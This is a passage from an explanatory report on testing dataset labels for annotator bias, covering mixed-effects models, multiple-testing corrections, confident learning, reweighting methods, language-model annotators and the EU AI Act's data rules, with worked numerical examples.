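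To test whether an index of 1.2 could arise by chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, keep each person's labels together, and recalculate the index many times. If few of the shuffled values reach the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This permutation test avoids treating one person's labels as independent, but a small pool limits how strong the evidence can be. With five women and five men, there are only 252 ways to choose which five people count as "women". Even if every woman were stricter than every man, the p-value for a gap in either direction could not fall below 2/252, or about 0.008.

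### Ten annotators and 2,000 labels

Suppose five women and five men each label the same 200 comments. The women mark 40% as offensive and the men 32%. Each group has supplied 1,000 labels, so if every label were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 percentage points. The 8-point gap is nearly four standard errors from zero, and an ordinary test would put the odds of a chance gap this large at about 1 in 5,000.

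The labels are not independent, though, because a strict annotator is strict 200 times over. The five women might have individual rates of 27%, 34%, 40%, 46% and 53%, which average 40% and have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the men vary as much, the evidence amounts to five rates against five other rates, and the standard error is

√(0.10² / 5 + 0.10² / 5) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 points. The gap is now only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce one at least this large about a quarter of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +23 points. The data fit no difference at all, and they also fit a very large one.

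Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps. If all ten annotators labelled 2,000 comments each, the first formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points, while the second would still give about 6. The investigator would need around 25 women and 25 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

### The mixed-effects model

Real datasets are messier than this, with annotators who label different numbers of items and only partly overlap. A mixed-effects model applies the same correction to them. For yes-or-no labels, it can take the form

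ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + γGᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that annotator i marks item j as offensive. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. On the right:

- α is the baseline, here the log-odds for an average man and an average item.
- Gᵢ is 1 if the annotator is a woman and 0 if not, and γ is the group difference. Rates of 40% and 32% correspond to odds of 0.67 and 0.47, so before any adjustment for individuals and items γ would be about 0.35, an odds ratio of 1.4.
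- uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient annotator i is than the average for their group.
- vⱼ is how offensive item j seems to annotators in general.

γ is a fixed effect, a single number that applies to the whole group. uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely they spread. Leaving out uᵢ repeats the mistake of counting 1,000 labels as 1,000 opinions. Leaving out vⱼ can make a group look strict because it received worse comments. For ratings on a scale, the left side can be the rating itself, with an error term added on the right.

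Chew and colleagues recommend models of this kind for splitting disagreement into its sources. In their formula for a label, ρᵢ represents an annotator's stable habits. The model divides ρᵢ into a part shared with the annotator's group (γGᵢ) and a part specific to the annotator (uᵢ).

A reanalysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels on four tasks, shows how much a random effect for the annotator can matter. Pei and Jurgens (2023) built the dataset for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* and concluded that annotators' backgrounds influence their decisions on all four tasks. For offensiveness, 262 people rated Reddit comments on a five-point scale, giving 13,036 ratings. The original model of these ratings had a random effect for the comment but none for the annotator. Maurer and colleagues fitted the model with and without a random effect for the annotator. Each difference below is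 relative to a reference group, such as men for gender.

| Annotators | Difference, without annotator effect | Standard error | Difference, with annotator effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | +0.18 | 0.04 | +0.19 | 0.16 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| Non-binary | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.16 |

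The estimates barely moved, but the standard errors grew to about 3.5 times their original size, and no demographic difference remained statistically significant. The 13,036 ratings held about as much information about groups as 1,000 independent ratings would. This doesn't show that the groups rate alike, because 262 people are too few to tell whether a gap of 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which would be substantial if real, exists. The reanalysis doesn't cover the other three tasks.

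### Differences on particular content

For tracing a model's bias, the overall gap is often less useful than where it falls. An interaction term picks this up:

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + γGᵢ + θTⱼ + δGᵢTⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here Tⱼ is 1 for one type of item, such as comments that contain a slur against women, and 0 for the rest. In this example, θ is how much more offensive men find comments with the slur than other comments, and γ is now the gap between women and men on the other comments. The extra gap on comments with the slur is δ, so the full gap on those comments is γ + δ.

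In the worked example, the average woman marked 80 of the 200 comments as offensive and the average man marked 64. If the 16 extra comments were all among the 40 that contained a slur, the gap would be 40 percentage points on those comments and zero on the other 160. If they were spread evenly, the gap would be 8 points on all comments. Both patterns give the same overall rates, but a model would learn different things about the slur from the two groups' labels only in the first.

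An interaction can also be easier to detect with few annotators, because it compares each person's labels on one type of content with the same person's labels on the rest, so general strictness cancels out. However, people also vary in how they react to slurs, so a careful model adds a random slope, wᵢTⱼ, for each annotator's own reaction to that type. Without this slope, the model understates the uncertainty in δ, just as it would understate the uncertainty in γ without uᵢ.

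Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues built *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) around this kind of split. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts: five with anti-Black statements, five in AAE and five with swearwords, with no post in more than one category. Participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with ratings of offensiveness.

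| Annotator trait | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | not significant | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | not significant | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | not significant | 0.25 |

Conservative participants were more lenient than liberal ones on anti-Black posts and stricter on swearing. In a dataset with both kinds of post, these differences would partly cancel out, so an analysis of overall rates could miss them.

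Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White participants gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on the AAE posts, which surprised the researchers. But only about 80 participants were Black, too few to rule out a modest difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Being Black is also not the same as speaking AAE.

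Another team led by Sap documented racial bias in toxicity labels in 2019 but did not measure the annotators' racial attitudes. In the newer study, participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, so the groups saw the same material. In a mixed model with an effect for each annotator, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Attitudes therefore seem to contribute to harsh labels for AAE, although the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they produce lenient labels for anti-Black posts.

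Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). It also can't be tied to particular people, because there is no public record of Perspective's annotators.

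Content also mattered in the larger reanalysis. In POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Maurer and colleagues found that no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own, but several had an effect in combination with other factors. In POPQUORN, older annotators' ratings rose more steeply with the number of hateful words in a comment. In the hate speech corpus, the oldest conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the oldest liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

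These interactions are probably less certain than they look, because the models had no random slopes, which would have taken too much computing power. The team also randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both.

### How a small share of variance can hide a bias

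Researchers often summarise group differences as the share of variance in labels that annotators' traits explain. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated this share for ten sets of labels on subjective questions such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Depending on the dataset, the traits included demographics, attitudes and habits. These traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, while the texts themselves explained up to about 70%. By comparison, such traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

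*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) is the source of another frequently quoted figure, that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variance in labels. It analyses 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. In a model without random effects, every demographic difference was highly significant. Once the model included random effects for tweets, annotators and languages, the differences by gender and age were no longer significant. Latino annotators, those with only a high school education and those living in Africa were still significantly less likely to call a tweet sexist.

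The 8% is the logistic model's residual variance as a share of the total, not the share explained by demographics. The researchers estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between annotators and 0.30 between languages, which adds up to 39.56. The residual variance of a logistic model is always π²/3, or about 3.29. The three random effects therefore make up 92.3% of the combined total, exactly the percentage the researchers report. To measure the demographic share, they would have needed to divide the variance of the model's fixed part by the total.

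Their estimates do show large differences between individuals. An annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had about ten times the average odds of calling a tweet sexist. Women's odds were about 6% higher than men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A consistent bias on one kind of content can produce shares this low. Suppose 5% of comments contain a slur that one community has reclaimed. Group A marks 80% of those comments as offensive, group B marks 20%, and both groups mark 30% of all other comments. If each group supplies half of the labels, group membership explains about 0.1% of the variance. Adding an interaction between group and comment type raises the figure to only about 2%.

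But if five annotators from group A vote independently on a comment with the slur, the majority will call it offensive 94% of the time. With five from group B, the figure is 6%. A model trained on group A's labels would learn to flag the slur, while one trained on group B's would learn to ignore it. The share of variance is small because it averages over all comments, most of which don't contain the slur, but the trained model will apply what it learned every time the slur appears.

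Hu and Collier's method tends to miss this sort of pattern because it doesn't include interactions between annotators' traits and content. For the larger set of posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*, they found that traits explained 4.5% of the variance. In the smaller set, racist beliefs alone explained about 26% of the variance in participants' average ratings of anti-Black posts (the square of the −0.51 correlation). The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging five ratings removes much of the noise in individual ratings, but part of the difference arises because the second figure covers only one kind of content.

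### Group averages and individual annotators

If groups label differently, knowing an annotator's group might help to predict their labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,648 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks. They trained a version of the open language model Llama 3 to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number.

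On new texts from annotators the model had already seen, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics added almost nothing. The small improvement from demographics was concentrated among people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so their profile worked like an ID number. Predictions for people with common profiles did not consistently improve, because the model had learned the habits of individuals and very little about groups.

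Groups may still label differently. In the worked example, "not offensive" is the more common answer among both women and men, so a program that knew only an annotator's gender would predict it for everyone, even if the 8-point gap were real. Bias in the combined labels depends on the difference between the groups' averages, and detecting that difference is a separate task from predicting one person's next label.

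*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) looks for the conditions in which demographics do improve predictions. Cai and Zafarani divided the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test data in 1,400 different ways, always testing on new comments and new annotators. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 50%. Demographics tended to help more when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. They also tended to help more when there was more training data, the answer options were finer, and the demographic profiles in the training and test data overlapped more.

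In one favourable division, using annotators' real demographics raised the AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%, while using demographics shuffled among annotators lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable division, real demographics made no difference. These are correlations across divisions of one dataset, and the conditions overlap, so they don't show which condition causes the gain.

The researchers then built a model that relies on demographics mainly when the text leaves it uncertain. With one underlying language model, its AUC on new annotators in the hate speech corpus rose from 87.1% to 87.4%. On POPQUORN, where the same annotators appeared in training and testing, it rose from 71.6% to 75.7%. Some of this larger gain may therefore come from recognising individuals by their profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues found. Shuffling the profiles cannot rule this out because it destroys both the demographic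 information and the clues to individual identity. POPQUORN also contains more contested comments, which could explain the difference. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2026) also report especially strong results for their demographic model where annotators disagree most.

The ecological fallacy is reading a group's average as the view of each member. Suppose the true averages in the worked example are 40% for women and 32% for men, and individuals in each group vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A randomly chosen man would still be stricter than a randomly chosen woman about 29% of the time. Developers make the same mistake if they ask a language model to label "as a woman" and treat the answers as women's views. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave four language models demographic personas,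 accuracy rarely improved and sometimes fell.

### Men, women and the quality of speech

Group differences are not confined to language that people find offensive. Developers of synthetic speech ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5 and use the average, the mean opinion score, both to compare systems and to train models that predict it. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MOS-Bias*, analysed 39,365 ratings from a public dataset in which eight people rated each recording. Men gave an average of 2.99 and women 2.89. The gap depended on the quality of the recording:

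| Average score of the recording | Men's rating minus women's |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.167 |
| 2–3 | 0.124 |
| 3–4 | 0.097 |
| 4–5 | 0.030 |

This is an interaction between group and item type, so subtracting a constant from men's ratings would not align the two groups. Part of the interaction may be a ceiling effect, since nobody can rate an excellent recording above 5.

The researchers report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the overall gap, but their test treats every rating as independent, which gives a standard error of about 0.012. If differences between listeners increased the standard error by a factor of 3.5, as they did in POPQUORN, the gap would still be 2.4 standard errors from zero. With a factor of 5, it would be only 1.7. The gap may well be real, but confirming it requires a model with an effect for each listener.

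Ren and colleagues also trained a standard prediction model on the average ratings, without any information about gender. Its mean squared error was 0.37 against men's ratings and 0.43 against women's, even though the average recording had more female listeners than male ones. They conclude that the model learned men's standards, but women's ratings may instead be harder to predict because they varied more. The model's predictions correlated almost equally with men's ratings (0.806) and women's (0.802), which suggests that it ranked recordings about equally well by either standard.

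### Small groups and many comparisons

Some differences appear only when an analysis combines traits. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran and colleagues describe earlier work in which safety ratings of chatbot conversations did not differ much by race or by gender, but did differ between groups defined by both. A model that only combines the separate effects of each trait cannot show this. In the sexism data, Mohammadi and colleagues estimated that being Black multiplied the odds of calling a tweet sexist by 5.5 and that living in Africa multiplied them by about 0.06. For a Black annotator in Africa, their model multiplies the two effects, which gives odds about 0.3 times those of a White annotator in Europe. It is not known whether this estimate is right for that group, because the model has no term for the combination of race and region.

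Adding such terms quickly leaves very few people in each group. Mohammadi and colleagues dropped 69 of 725 annotators, including all three who identified as Middle Eastern, because their groups or combinations were too rare. This keeps the model stable, but the results don't cover the people who were dropped.

Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, instead used a Bayesian multilevel model, which keeps small groups but pulls their estimates towards the overall average. In a simple version, the weight on a group's own average is

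τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

where τ is the standard deviation between groups, σ the standard deviation between annotators within a group, and n the number of annotators in it. Suppose τ is 5 points, σ is 10 points and a group's rate is 12 points above the overall average. With three annotators the weight is 0.43, and the model estimates a difference of about 5 points. With 50 annotators the weight is 0.93, and the estimate is 11. Small groups therefore produce fewer false alarms, but a real difference in a small group will look smaller than it is. Using safety labels for 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found that combinations of race, gender and age mattered, as did the degree of harm in the conversation.

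Testing many groups also produces false positives. If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Two genders, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. Testing each combination on three types of content makes 120 comparisons, about six of which would look significant by chance.

In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked 98 people from seven ethnic groups to judge the income, warmth, competence, status and competitiveness of people in portraits. The labellers' ethnicity affected their judgements of income, competence and status overall. The crucial test for whether labels treat people unequally, though, is whether labellers of different ethnicities rank the portrait groups differently. Of the five tests of that interaction, only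 the one for competitiveness was significant (p = 0.043). This is weak evidence, because five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time.

Two corrections for multiple testing are common. Holm's method, which Sap and colleagues used for associations they had not predicted, compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The results before that point count as significant, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / m, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the results it counts as significant are false positives. For p-values of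 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.60, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while the first four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

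## Testing labels when nobody recorded who made them

Many datasets keep only one combined label for each item, so an investigator can't compare the annotator groups behind it. The investigator can still test whether the labels are biased against some of the people in the data, such as speakers of one dialect or people with darker skin. They can have new annotators relabel a sample, use a model to find labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest, or assume how the bias works and calculate what the labels would have been without it. Each method is cheaper than the one before it but relies more on assumptions that the dataset can't confirm.

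### Relabelling a random sample

To audit labels by relabelling, an investigator draws items at random from each group of interest and recruits new annotators, who represent the chosen standard, to label them without seeing the old labels. The investigator then counts how often the new labels reverse the old ones.

The POPQUORN dataset was built with a panel like this. Its creators randomly sampled 1,500 comments from an existing collection and recruited 262 people to rate them, using quotas meant to mirror the US population (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*). They wanted to create a new dataset, not audit the old labels, but an audit would use the same steps.

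The number of items limits what the audit can detect. Suppose a panel finds an undeserved "toxic" label on 30 of 200 comments in a dialect (15%) and on 20 of 200 other comments (10%). The standard error of the gap is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.033

so the 5-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The investigator would need about 680 comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. If the dialect makes up 5% of the dataset, a simple random sample would have to contain about 13,600 comments to include that many, so it is much cheaper to sample each group separately.

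The number of annotators matters too. Each POPQUORN comment received about nine ratings, and 65 of the 262 annotators were not white, so each comment got roughly two ratings from non-white people. That is too few to establish how any one community would read a particular comment. A small panel's majority can also differ from the population's by chance. If 60% of a population considers a comment harmless, five people drawn from it at random will still produce a "toxic" majority about 32% of the time. An investigator can measure this by having two panels label the same part of the sample and counting how often their labels differ.

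A relabelling audit assumes that the panel represents the stated standard and answers the same question as the original annotators. In 2019, for example, Sap and colleagues' new labels for the Founta tweets matched the original ones only loosely. If both the people and the instructions have changed, the audit can show that the old labels differ from the panel's, but not which change caused the difference.

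### Flagging labels that don't fit the pattern

Confident learning needs no new annotators. It trains a model on the existing labels and flags those that the model finds improbable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, set out the method and adapt it to label bias. For toxicity labels, it would work like this:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and predict probabilities for the fifth, then rotate, so that no item's own label influences its prediction.
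2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives it across the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold. Suppose it is 0.80 for "toxic" and 0.90 for "harmless".
3. Flag an item if the model favours a different label and gives it a probability above that label's threshold. A comment labelled toxic gets a flag if its probability of being harmless is 0.95, but not if it is 0.85.
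4. Scale up the counts to allow for items that passed neither threshold. If 300 comments have the label "toxic", and 200 pass as toxic and 40 as harmless, the estimated number of errors is 40/240 × 300 = 50.

To test for label bias, the investigator compares the share of flagged labels across the groups in the data. However, the standard method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true label. It therefore assumes that a harmless comment is equally likely to be mislabelled in any dialect, which is what the audit is supposed to test.

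Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may also give low probabilities to correct labels for an under-represented group because its training data has few examples from that group. The group can then have a high flag rate even if its labels are perfect. They train a separate model on each group's items, check the whole dataset with both models, and lower the thresholds by reducing the influence of very high probabilities. A model trained on one group's labels can't learn the annotators' bias against the other, but its training data may contain little of the other group's language.

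*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested how well confident learning detects a known bias. In image segmentation, the label is a mask that marks which pixels belong to the foreground. The researchers took 30,000 pictures of faces, left the men's masks unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They flagged pixels where the model's confident prediction differed from the mask, and measured the flagged area as a share of all pixels that the mask or the model marked as foreground.

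The audit worked well at first. The flag rate for men stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%, while the rate for women rose from 3.1% with no shrunken masks to 9.3% when a quarter were shrunken and 15.0% when half were. Most of the flagged pixels in the women's pictures were missing from the masks, so the audit also showed the direction of the bias. It didn't depend on well-calibrated probabilities. Making the model's predictions far more or less confident hardly changed the number of flags, because the thresholds moved with the predictions.

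The signal weakened as more of the women's masks became wrong. The table shows the flag rate for men and women combined and the model's confident errors on women as judged against the original masks.

| Share of women's masks shrunk | Flag rate, men and women | Model's errors on women, against original masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
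| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

When a quarter of the masks were shrunken, the model still outlined women almost correctly, so the bad masks stood out. Once all of them were shrunken, the model learned to outline women too tightly, so its predictions matched the labels and the flag rate fell almost to its starting level. An investigator who saw only the 3.1% flag rate would conclude that the labels were nearly clean.

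The same failure would probably occur in the Davidson dataset, where nearly all AAE tweets had a toxic label. A model trained on these labels would assign a high probability of "toxic" to almost any AAE tweet, so confident learning might flag as errors the few that annotators had correctly labelled harmless.

Flag rates can also differ when the labels are equally good. Parikh and colleagues tinted some of the images in a set of microscope images of cells, but at first gave all of them masks in the same careful style. The flag rate was 10.2% for tinted images and 7.6% for the rest. They then introduced label bias by giving every tinted image a slightly wider mask, and the gap narrowed, with rates of 10.0% and 8.1%.

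This makes the results for real skin images hard to interpret. Before the researchers changed any labels, the flag rate was 27.2% for images of darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, but those lesions may also be harder to see. Lesion size could also contribute, because an outlining error of a given width takes up a larger share of a small lesion's area. In a related skin dataset, the lesions annotators marked were smaller on darker skin. The researchers treat flag rates as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of the true error rate.

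A few trusted labels can resolve much of this uncertainty. In a smaller experiment where half of the women's masks were shrunk, the model's overlap with the correct masks was 10.7 percentage points lower for women than for men. Further training on 200 images with correct masks reduced the gap to 0.5 points. A model trained only on the men's pictures had a gap of 1.3 points, but an investigator could use this approach only after establishing which group's labels were sound.

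### Assuming a form for the bias

If the same bias affects all of a group's labels, no pattern within that group will reveal it. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, fill this gap by assuming that true labels exist and satisfy a fairness condition, and that annotators tried to be accurate but were biased against certain groups. One such condition is demographic parity, which requires positive labels to be equally common in each group and in the population as a whole.

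Their model takes the recorded labels to be as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. It measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It follows that

P_recorded(y | x) ∝ P_true(y | x) × exp(−Σₖ λₖcₖ(x, y))

where x is an item, y a possible label, cₖ the fairness condition for group k and λₖ the strength of the bias. Under demographic parity with yes-or-no labels, the formula means that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every item in a group.

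Suppose annotator bias triples the odds that comments in a dialect are labelled "toxic". If a type of comment has a true 20% probability of being toxic, its odds are 0.25. The bias raises them to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The method corrects for this by changing how much each label counts in training, without changing the labels themselves. In this example, "toxic" labels in the dialect get a weight of 1/4 and "harmless" labels a weight of 3/4. Among 100 such comments, the 43 toxic labels then count for about 11 and the 57 harmless ones for about 43, which brings the toxic share back to about 20%.

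In practice nobody knows the factor, so the algorithm searches for it. It trains a model, measures how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of items.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Ordinary training on these labels gave 88.2% accuracy and their method gave 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on the correct labels. But they had given the method the correct proportion of 2s, 10%. The test shows that the method can recover from biased labels when it is given the true rate, which an investigator usually doesn't know.

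On five datasets about people, the method made predictions much more even across groups, but its effect on the error rate varied widely. Under demographic parity, the error rate rose from 9.4% to 9.6% for predicting who would buy a bank product, and from 11.6% to 30.1% for predicting which communities had high crime. These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so if a label is biased, a prediction that corrects it counts as an error. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the increase is a real loss of accuracy.

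The method will therefore treat accurate labels as biased if the fairness condition is wrong. Suppose 30% of one group's comments really are toxic and 10% of another's, perhaps because someone collected the first set by searching for slurs. Demographic parity treats the difference as bias. Reducing a 30% probability to 10% means dividing the odds by about four, and the same division reduces 60% to about 27%. The model would then leave up comments that are more likely toxic than not.

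The assumed pattern of bias can also be wrong. If annotators misread only one reclaimed slur, adjusting all of a group's comments by the same factor will correct comments containing the slur too little and the group's other comments too much.

Other researchers assume that annotators flip a fixed share of labels. Zhang and colleagues describe several versions of this assumption, which can give very different answers. In a hypothetical case, assessors rate 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B as suitable, although the true rates are equal.

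| Assumption | True rate in both groups | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors wrongly reject suitable people in B only | 60% | A third of suitable people in B |
| Assessors wrongly accept unsuitable people in A only | 40% | A third of unsuitable people in A |
| Both errors occur at the same rate | 50% | A fifth of suitable people in B and of unsuitable people in A |

All three fit the recorded labels perfectly. To choose between them, an investigator needs outside evidence, such as a relabelled sample.

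### When a language model made the labels

If a language model made the labels, it has no age, race or education to record, but an investigator can check which people's labels they resemble. Brown and colleagues compared labels from three models with those of individual annotators on four sets of comments and emails, using three prompts for each. The models' agreement with annotators depended mostly on how much the annotators disagreed with each other. Demographics had little effect. A model was at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another, and the group it agreed with more changed between datasets. The researchers concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label data.

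In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) found a more consistent pattern in 23 open-weight models that rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the spread of ratings in each group of annotators. Without any demographic prompt, all instruction-tuned models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and closest to people with a college education. The average gap between White and Black annotators equalled moving about 19% of a model's probability by one step on the five-point scale.

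These results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams used the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness, and on those ratings Brown and colleagues' models also tended to agree more with white annotators. The opposite result came from a different dataset. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one group. In the politeness data, Black annotators gave higher ratings than average and Asian annotators gave lower ones, so combining them hides both differences. Because both teams averaged over many texts, neither result rules out a large gap on a particular kind of content.

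Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether a model could fill in for the missing annotators if the prompt told it to answer as a member of a group. Such prompts moved base models, which have had no instruction tuning, closer to every group on average. But they moved instruction-tuned models away from Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. The table compares how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average with how far the prompt moved the tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

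| Task and group | Annotators' actual difference | Shift caused by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The prompts tended to raise ratings whether or not the group itself gave higher ratings, which looks more like a stereotype than a perspective. But the evidence on any one group is weaker than the paper suggests. The first difference, +0.052, is about 0.2 points on the original five-point scale. When Maurer and colleagues analysed the same ratings and allowed for differences between individual annotators, their estimate for Black annotators had a standard error of 0.16 points. The confidence intervals for the prompts' effects reflect variation between models, not this uncertainty about the annotators.

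Giving a model a more detailed profile of an annotator doesn't reliably improve its agreement with annotators. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes with five open models on five tasks. On toxicity, giving Mistral an annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised its agreement from 0.28 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politeness, adding race lowered DeepSeek's agreement from 0.24 to 0.10.

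Prompts with one to three attributes usually did best, and prompts with all eight never did best on toxicity. Part of this may be luck, because eight attributes make 28 pairs but only one full set, so pairs had more chances to score well.

These models are smaller or older than today's strongest, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger models were no better at adopting a group's view. Until someone shows otherwise, an investigator shouldn't use prompted models to reconstruct what missing annotators would have answered. Model-made labels also depend on the wording and layout of the task, so anyone tracing them needs to know the exact model and prompt.

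### Records, privacy and the law

Most of the uncertainty in these methods comes from missing records that would have been cheap to keep at the time.

| Record | What a later investigator can test with it |
|---|---|
| Every annotator's own label, with a code in place of a name | Differences between individuals, and the effect of combining their labels |
| Annotators' own descriptions of their background, with the option not to answer | Differences between annotator groups |
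| Every version of the instructions and screens, with the order and time of each label | Effects of the annotation instrument |
| The method of choosing items and recruiting annotators | Whether different groups saw comparable items |
| For model-made labels, the model version, prompt and settings | Whether the same setup reproduces the labels |

Replacing names with codes doesn't make annotators anonymous. The categories that Occhipinti and colleagues used for gender, age, race and education allow 144 combinations, and the offensiveness ratings came from 251 people, fewer than two per combination on average. Anyone who knows that a coworker took part might be able to find that person's row and see every judgement they made about race, sex or politics. Storing backgrounds separately from labels reduces the risk. Using broader categories does too, but it also hides differences between smaller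 groups.

In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to have suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must also state what they assume the data measure, check the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. Datasets must be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies this standard to datasets "including the labels". The technical documentation must also cover labelling procedures, according to the engineering association VDE.

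Article 10 does not explicitly require developers to keep annotator-level labels or record annotators' backgrounds. A developer could document its labelling procedure in detail and still lack the data needed to test for differences between annotator groups. Article 10 also would not normally cover a toxicity model, because comment moderation is not among the high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that the Act lists in Annex III.

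The article also does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Humans in the Loop's *EU AI Act Training Data*.

The amendments also changed the rules on sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, health and political opinions. A paragraph of Article 10 used to let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and carefully safeguarded, according to the National Law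 Review.

Article 4a allows the processing only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The developer must use pseudonyms, restrict and document access, and record why the processing was necessary. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

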